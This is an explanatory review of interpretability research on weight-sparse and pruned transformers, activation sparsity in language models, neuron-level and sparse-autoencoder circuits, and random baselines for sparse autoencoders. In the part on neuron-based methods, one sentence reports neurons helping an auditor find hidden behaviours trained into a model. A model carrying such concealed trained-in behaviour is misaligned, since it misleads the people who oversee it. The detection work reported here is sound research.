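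Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size is, because nobody had used the error to find the explanation.

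Sparser weights also raised the kurtosis of the residual stream, which suggests that its activations became sparser too. Kurtosis is an uncertain measure of sparsity, though, because a few extreme coordinates can also raise it, as they do in ordinary models trained with Adam.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, in part because graphics processors multiply whole blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes. As a possible way around the extra computation, they trained a sparse model together with maps that translate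 between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark.

### Small circuits and single weights

A search for small circuits can find one that the model does not use. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was less consistent on a third. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the next word should be "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing the right pronoun had about ten nodes.

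One reason is LayerNorm. Removing nodes makes the vector shorter, and LayerNorm then scales up what is left, so a few nodes with little influence in the full model can determine the answer. When Drori kept LayerNorm's scale from the full model, the circuits became much larger. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to weight-sparse training, and suspects that setting the removed nodes to zero instead of their average made it worse.

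Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights, so they did not have to choose a task or search for a circuit. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write rules for where the weight matters. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. For a good rule, the first restoration recovers at least 75% of the lost accuracy and the second recovers at most 25%. A good rule must also apply to no more than half of all tokens.

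On new text, 15.0% of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models that share an architecture and training stories. In the sparse model 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. In a less strict test on a single new sample of text, the figures were 17.2% and 9.0%. Noise may explain some of the gap, because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes so little that a rule is hard to confirm. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description.

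### Removing weights after training

Pruning a finished model produces sparse weights with much less compute. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images, and then trained it further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups. Zhang's measure of this modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed.

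Pruning did not make the circuits simpler. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about that class, and compared circuits that did so equally well. The circuits contained on average 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more in the pruned models. Pruning also did not reduce how many nodes the circuits for different classes shared. The circuits in the pruned models had about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

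Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same further training. Its circuits grew slightly, but the pruned model's circuits grew more. To avoid the problem that Drori found, Zhang limited how much LayerNorm could scale up the remaining nodes. Without this limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than dense ones.

This raises a doubt about the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found, because they counted edges. A model with fewer connections per node has fewer edges even if its circuits contain just as many nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks, so counting edges probably doesn't explain the whole difference. However, Drori's comparison did not limit LayerNorm.

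Training under a limit also has a plausible advantage over pruning. Suppose four neurons represent a concept together, each with an activation of 0.5, and a later neuron receives it through four weights of 0.5, for a total input of 1. If pruning leaves only one of these weights, the total drops to 0.25. Further training can restore the total by raising the remaining weight to 2, but the later neuron then responds four times as strongly to everything else that the remaining neuron represents. If the limit applies during training, the concept can move to a single neuron with an activation of 1, and a single weight of 1 is enough.

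Zhang proposes a similar explanation but has not tested it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights. Gao and colleagues also start with a dense model, but they remove weights over the first half of training, so their models do much of their learning under the limit. Another way to give a model new units is to rewrite its trained matrices as products of sparse ones. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports that, in models with up to 27 billion parameters, this gives a better balance between the size and accuracy of circuits than learned sparse replacements do.

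### Fewer units or fewer connections

Training under a limit on either neurons or weights seems to concentrate concepts in fewer units. There is weaker evidence that routing does this, and the results of pruning show that zeros alone do not. The methods also differ in how much they leave a researcher to examine.

| Model | Units that can be active for a token | Non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| TopK MLP layers, 8 of 8,192 neurons | 0.1% | nearly all |
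| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | nearly all |
| Sparsest weight-sparse transformers | 25% | 0.1% |
| Vision transformer after pruning | no limit | 10% or 30% |

Only a strict limit on activations makes the list of active units short enough to read for each token. In a typical weight-sparse transformer, a layer can still take input from 512 coordinates of the residual stream, but each coordinate connects to so few neurons that its effects are easier to trace. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* adds that sparse weights rule out interference weights, the accidental connections between overlapping features. A limit on activations leaves those connections in place, but they have no effect while the units they start from are inactive.

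Weight sparsity and activation sparsity can also work together. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the balance between performance and circuit size in their weight-sparse models, but too much made it worse.

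## Are the neurons of ordinary language models already sparse?

Most language models are trained without any rule that limits how many neurons can be active, but many neurons still do little for any given token. How sparse a model is depends on whether a neuron must output exactly zero to count as inactive, or can output a value too small to matter.

### Exact zeros

Some recent models use the squared ReLU, which squares the output of a ReLU and so is exactly zero whenever the ReLU is. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted these zeros in two such models, because storing only the nonzero activations saves memory during training. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, 92.73% of MLP activations were zero on average. The share hardly depended on the text, and the lowest average for any of 256 batches was 91.76%.

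Many of these zeros appear during training. In a GPT-style model with 162 million parameters, the share of zeros began at about 50%, as expected if random weights make half of the pre-activations negative. It then rose quickly to 82%, although the loss did not reward sparsity.

Leaving out a neuron whose activation is exactly zero does not change the model's output. Some of the 7% of neurons that are not at zero in Nemotron-H-8B are probably weak enough to leave out as well. Still, in a layer of 20,000 neurons, 7% would be about 1,400 for every token.

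### Weak activations in gated layers

In most current language models, hardly any neuron outputs exactly zero, because the MLP layers use gated functions such as SwiGLU. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate input *g* and a second value *u*, and multiplies them after applying a function to the first:

*h* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g*/(1 + exp(−*g*))

The SiLU is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is large and negative. In between, it dips to about −0.28.

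| Gate input *g* | Second value *u* | Activation *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

A gated neuron can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and some researchers call these directions its poles. When the gate input is negative, the activation is usually weak.

Since there are no exact zeros to count, researchers measure functional sparsity, the share of activations they can set to zero with little effect on the model's performance. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept each layer's largest activations by absolute value until they made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total. For example, the absolute values of (4, −2, 1, 0.5, −0.5) add up to 8, so a fraction of 75% keeps 4 and −2 and sets the other three to zero. They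 zeroed more activations until a model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell below 99% of its original value.

By this standard, they could remove 50% of the activations in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 74% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Multiplying the remaining shares by the number of neurons in each model gives the number that it still needs:

| Gemma 3 model | Neurons | Share kept | Kept per token | Kept per layer |
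|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 180,000 | 50% | 89,000 | 3,400 |
| 4B | 348,000 | 41% | 144,000 | 4,200 |
| 12B | 737,000 | 31% | 225,000 | 4,700 |
| 27B | 1,333,000 | 26% | 345,000 | 5,600 |

The share falls by half, while the number of neurons kept almost quadruples. The larger models' extra layers account for more of that increase than the extra neurons in each layer do.

The removable share also depends on the model family, the training and the task. It was 52% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached 84% in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B. Far more activations could be removed on some benchmarks than on others. In a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, removing activations tended to make the answers longer, and on a test of general knowledge more of them hit the length limit. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound because they used one simple rule for all layers.

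### Circuits made of neurons

A model may need many neurons for a token but only a few of them for one decision. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model has about 459,000 neurons. Each example is a pair of sentence openings, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The researchers measured how much higher the model scored the right verb form than the wrong one, such as "are" over "is" after "The parents". They selected neurons using 300 pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the selection on 40 new pairs.

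About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to those studies' use of the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as "neurons". Unlike the entries of the hidden vector, those coordinates are not a privileged basis. Switching to the hidden vector made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

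The rest of the gap came from the method for finding important neurons. Switching off each neuron in turn would be slow, so researchers use the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in an activation. But the gradient may change on the way from a neuron's activation in one sentence to its activation in the other. The usual solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points along the way, ten in this case. Arora and colleagues obtained better results with RelP, a method that needs only one gradient. It treats the model as linear for the current input by holding the attention patterns, the scaling in normalisation layers and the SiLU's multiplier fixed. The importance of a neuron is then

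(*a* − *a*′) × gradient

where *a* and *a*′ are its activations in the two sentences. The linear version serves only to choose the neurons. The researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

The circuit needs few neurons partly because of how it is tested. Neurons outside the circuit keep their average activation over the dataset, so they can still supply whatever the sentences have in common, and the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. The circuit also has many connections. When Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most important neurons and removed connections instead, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

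They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

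Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because of their descriptions, so this example shows that some important neurons are readable but gives little evidence about the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Another explanation for polysemantic neurons

If individual neurons are useful units after all, polysemantic neurons may have a simpler cause than superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence, some of which he had helped to produce.

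In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that seemed to spread over several dog neurons in the next layer. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

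The image classifier InceptionV1 also had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. When Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret, although the network's size and training data were the same. This is hard to explain if the original neurons combined unrelated things only because there were too few of them. Smaller versions of the new network had coarser neurons, such as one for cars of every kind, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. But an image classifier may have far fewer features to represent than a language model, so this result may not apply to language models.

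Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models acquire apparently unrelated meanings one step at a time. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think these meanings were an arbitrary mixture. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understandable. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

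The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one job, but a stricter judge might count them as separate jobs. Elhage and colleagues had the same difficulty with SoLU neurons. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the figure as precise.

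### Removing the weakest 92%

The more a model relies on weak activations, the more their meaning matters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested this reliance in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2.0, for example, perplexity would have risen from 7.4 to 7.8.

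To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons activate each one and which later neurons use its output. They sorted each neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but report that even these have few modes.

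AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, an easier task than telling them from passages on a similar subject. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues focus on strong activations because they found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range.

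A small rise in average loss can hide a larger drop in ability, as the ARC-Easy scores of TopK language models showed. Reasoning seems to be one such ability, since Tigges and colleagues describe restoring it with what they call double-negative activations. The name seems to refer to neurons whose gate input and second value are both negative, as in the last row of the table of gated activations. Multiplying the SiLU of the gate input by the second value then gives a positive but usually small activation, because the SiLU never falls below −0.28. A rule that keeps only the strongest activations will therefore drop most of these, regardless of their combined effect.

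Other evidence suggests that small negative values can matter. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2026) reports that setting only the negative pre-activations of a small set of neurons to zero raised perplexity substantially and sharply reduced performance on two grammar benchmarks. Making the same change to many more of the other neurons, enough to raise perplexity by the same amount, left grammar largely intact but did more damage on other benchmarks, so two models with the same perplexity can have lost quite different abilities.

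### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually call a neuron polysemantic because of the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. This is always a multiple of the neuron's column of *W*₂, so only its size and sign can change. They built a tool to translate these vectors into words. It is based on a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

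One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron did not mention the name. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

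This is evidence against one part of the superposition hypothesis, that each neuron represents several unrelated features. Another part is that each feature is spread over many neurons, and the results on this are mixed. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read the fact from them.

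Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and the concepts they added, then used them for practical tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into a model.

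### The same test on 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), published on 28 November, reports results for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they had no experts, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study kept Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it.

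In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed for each token nevertheless rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
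| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, and the share it needs is 0.57 times as large, so it needs about 20 times as many neurons. The increase is much smaller across the Granite models, but they also cover a much narrower range of sizes. Two Granite mixture-of-experts models followed the same pattern, mostly because the larger one has more layers.

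The results of Szatkowski and colleagues imply the same trend in Gemma 3, although they used a different rule and measured accuracy instead of loss. Part of the increase that inneratom-ai found may come from setting the limit as a percentage of the loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. The limit allows a loss of 3.0 to rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 to rise by only 0.058. A fixed absolute limit would probably make the number of neurons rise more slowly with model size.

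inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Goodfire's model. Besides the experts that the router selects, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs for every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and did not include it in the 7.8% of neurons they kept. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. This implies that the shared expert has about 500 neurons, more than the 320 that the rule keeps from all the other experts together. Ranking all these neurons in one list is more efficient, and the model then needs 12% of them, or about 550 per layer, for the same rise in loss.

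Another objection is that neurons in experts may look selective partly because the router sorts the tokens. A neuron looks selective if its strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but a neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there. If those tokens were all forms of 50 words, even a neuron with random weights could respond to at most 50 words. To test how much the sorting matters, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar vectors together. In the two mixture-of-experts models tested, the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups as with the router's, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting.

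This control doesn't affect the finding that most activations are weak. The selectivity is also still real, since in normal use an expert's neurons never run on tokens that aren't routed to it, but the control shows that researchers should not attribute all of the selectivity to the neurons' own weights. The result may not hold for Goodfire's model, on which inneratom-ai has yet to run the control. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

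The reply included a request for criticism from Goodfire, but no public answer seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another commentator, testingthewaters (2026), raised the question of which texts the tests use. Interpretability is meant partly to anticipate what a model will do in unexpected situations, where neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may behave differently. Szatkowski and colleagues had already found that the share of removable activations varies between familiar benchmarks.

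### Sparse by share or by number

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Both found that most activations in the models they measured are weak, and that removing them increases average loss only slightly. In the reply, inneratom-ai also credits Transluce, the research organisation behind the study by Arora and colleagues, with showing that neurons can form sparse and faithful circuits, but disputes whether a falling share is enough to call larger models clean.

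The share of neurons is the natural measure for saving computation, because it shows how much of the work a program might skip. Someone who wants to check everything a model does for a token needs the absolute number. The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 27B come to about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers, compared with eight per layer in the main TopK model of Korznikov and colleagues. Explaining a single behaviour may take only a few hundred neurons, but the explanation leaves out everything the compared inputs have in common.

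In the simple model of overlapping directions, the noise from interference grows with the number of active features divided by the number of dimensions. Szatkowski and colleagues' figures imply that Gemma 3 1B needs about three neurons per layer for every coordinate of its residual stream, while Gemma 3 27B needs about one. By this measure, the larger model has a lower risk of interference, even though it uses almost four times as many neurons in total. The comparison is rough, because a neuron need not correspond to one feature and the outputs of many layers accumulate in the same stream.

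These counts don't show whether each neuron has one meaning. A model could use 286,000 neurons for a token and have each one represent a single feature, or use only 300 that are all polysemantic. Cammarata's estimate of 90% is about meaning, while inneratom-ai has so far measured only sparsity and the selectivity of neurons in experts. Having people or models label the neurons would be a more direct test, and inneratom-ai plans to publish a study that does this.

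## Do sparse features show which concepts a model actually uses?

A probe may decode a concept from a model's activations, or a latent for the concept may be active, without the model's output depending on the concept. People often say that the model "uses" the concept on this evidence alone.

### Decodable, active and used

Suppose that a model has to choose between "are" and "is" after "The parents in Paris", and that its activation vector is

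*x* = 3*p* + 1*n*

where *p* is a direction for Paris and *n* is a direction for a plural subject. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. With a singular subject, the coefficient of *n* would be 0 instead of 1. The later layers turn the vector into a score for "are" over "is":

score = 2(*n* · *x*) − 1

The score is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, so the model always picks the right verb. A probe that computes *n* · *x* also distinguishes plural from singular every time. But a TopK SAE with *K* = 1 keeps only the stronger direction, so its plural latent is off even though the plural can be decoded from *x*. Its Paris latent is on, but subtracting 3*p* from *x* leaves the score at 1, so what that latent represents doesn't affect the verb.

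The output can also depend on a concept whose latent is inactive. If we replace *x* with the SAE's reconstruction, 3*p*, the score falls to −1 and the model outputs "The parents in Paris is".

### Causal tests

The indirect effect of a component *a*, such as a latent's activation, measures how much the output depends on it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

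IE = *m*(input, with *a* set to *a*′) − *m*(input)

Here *m* measures the output, for example as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". *a*′ is the value of *a* on a second input, such as the same sentence with a singular subject. If there is no natural second input, they set *a* to zero.

Ablating a latent requires some care when the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, run the later layers on the reconstruction *x*′ twice, with and without latent *i*:

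Δ = *φ*(*x*′ − *fᵢdᵢ*) − *φ*(*x*′)

where *φ* stands for the rest of the model, *fᵢ* is the latent's activation and *dᵢ* is its decoder column. In the example, the score is −1 both times, so the Paris latent has no effect. If we compared the ablated reconstruction with the original *x* instead, the score would seem to drop by 2, and the Paris latent would get the blame for the missing plural. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, avoid the problem by subtracting the latent's contribution from the original vector, which leaves the reconstruction error in place.

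A latent may contribute to the output even if removing it has no effect, because other units can produce the same output. The sparse model's circuit for "mirror" was one such backup.

Steering adds a latent's direction instead of removing it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write this as

*x*′ = *x* + *αmᵢdᵢ*

where *mᵢ* is a typical scale for the latent, such as its highest activation, and *α* sets the strength. Adding enough of *n* to a sentence with a singular subject would turn "is" into "are". This shows that the later layers respond to the direction, but it does not show that the model was using the concept before anyone added it.

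For a circuit *C*, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average activation and compute

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *M* is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every node at its average. Subtracting *m*(∅) matters because a model can do fairly well without any information about the particular input. If the full model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.9 and the empty circuit gives it 0.5, the simple ratio of probabilities credits the empty circuit with 0.56. The formula gives it zero. To test completeness, they apply the same formula to everything except the circuit, and the ideal result is again zero.

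### Circuits made of latents

Marks and colleagues used these measures to study how Pythia-70M, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained, so the researchers also included each SAE's error vector as a node in the circuit.

Fewer than 100 nodes in the latent circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Removing a few of the latent circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to choose the verb. However, the comparison somewhat favors the latent circuit. One error node can carry a whole vector of information, and performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the residual stream's error nodes. In addition, many of the "neurons" were actually coordinates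 of layer outputs, a choice that Arora and colleagues later blamed for large neuron circuits.

One of the circuits handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and help carry information about the subject to the end of the clause. Marks and colleagues included only 86 nodes to keep the circuit small enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness was 0.21, which means it leaves out about four fifths of the effect.

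A second experiment provides better evidence that the latents' labels mean something. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using texts in which every professor was male and every nurse female. On balanced data, it got the profession right only 62% of the time, and its answers matched gender 87% of the time. A person then inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to professions, without needing any examples of male nurses or female professors. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance. After retraining on the same biased data with those latents off, accuracy reached 93%, as high as that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

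In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents, as described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph whose nodes are active latents and whose edges show how much each latent contributes to later ones. They copied the attention patterns from the original model, so the graphs do not show why the model attends to particular words. Error nodes account for the difference between the transcoder's output and the model's.

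For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The main steps in the graph are:

1. Latents for "Dallas" activate latents for "Texas".
2. Latents for "capital" activate latents that make the model say the name of a capital.
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" latents together activate latents for saying "Austin".

There is also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

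Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the latents before they tested the graph in the original model. When they set the "Dallas" group to negative values, the "Texas" latents became less active, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group made the "say a capital" latents less active and left "Texas" mostly unaffected. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

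The result of the swap is hard to explain unless later layers get the state from those latents, or from something closely tied to them. But the swap required artificial activations, and replacing Texas with something other than a US state required larger ones. Changes in latents before the intervention layer are also weak evidence, because the method makes them agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the model's output.

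"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents attribution graphs for examples chosen because the method worked on them. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs are built with a cross-layer transcoder, which can produce the right output by a different route from the model. If the model infers B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one, a single transcoder latent for A can produce both B and C directly. Because training favours using fewer latents, the transcoder may learn this shortcut instead of the model's actual steps.

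### Recovering known neurons

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the correct list of features. Korznikov and colleagues could check in their sparse transformer because each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons and uses only eight for each token. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and *K* = 8. The SAE received the layer's output, and the transcoder received the layer's input.

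They then compared the vector that each true neuron adds to the residual stream with the most similar vector in the learned dictionary. The cosine similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, or angles of about 45 and 62 degrees. The best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24, so both methods found real structure. On average, though, even the transcoder's directions were far from an exact match.

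The SAE's result is surprising because its assumptions held exactly. Every output of the layer was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, with non-negative coefficients, and the SAE's decoder was large enough to hold the whole list. The SAE's reconstruction error was only 3.8%, so directions quite different from the listed vectors could still reconstruct the outputs well.

The transcoder had one advantage besides its training objective. The true layer chooses its active neurons by applying a single matrix and TopK to its input, and the transcoder can copy this rule exactly. The SAE must identify the eight active vectors from their sum, and a single matrix may not be enough when the vectors overlap. To test whether the matching rule explained the gap, Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods with different values of *K* and with BatchTopK. The transcoder still did much better.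 With *K* = 4, for example, it scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378. But it could still copy most of the rule, so these tests do not fully separate the effect of the rule from that of the training objective. In either case, the layer's input helps to identify the neurons that produced its output.

### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were active far more often than others. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequently active.

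A few frequent features can account for much of the variance. In the frequency distribution the researchers used, the most frequent 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations. The test is also hard because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the noise formula for random directions gives a typical error of 0.45, so a simple threshold of 0.5 would produce hundreds of false alarms for each input. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK still recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. The reconstruction error alone was not enough to tell which SAE had found the features.

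The researchers also used real activations to compare trained SAEs with versions with partly random weights, at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, fitted to the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
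| Fully trained | nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | decoder directions, but they can move a little | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, a learned mask selects which latents to copy from one input to another. For example, the edit should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. Language models described the latents of the soft-frozen decoder about as accurately as those of the trained SAE (0.88 versus 0.90).

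Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The results support this, but the baselines are less random than their names suggest. Two of the three have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and probing depends only on that. The soft-frozen decoder's directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the sparse transformer, the fully trained SAE's average similarity was only 0.465. When the researchers raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

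The frozen encoder is the clearest control, because each of its latents responds to a random direction. In the probing test, it achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance. No single baseline equalled the trained SAE on every measure, and the comparison in the abstract uses the best baseline for each measure. Across all models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

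The causal editing test also provides little evidence about individual latents. Hoang and colleagues ran it on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B with other SAEs, and the learned mask selected between 2,828 and 12,900 latents to change a city's country. A combination of thousands of latents can be useful for editing even if no single latent represents the concept.

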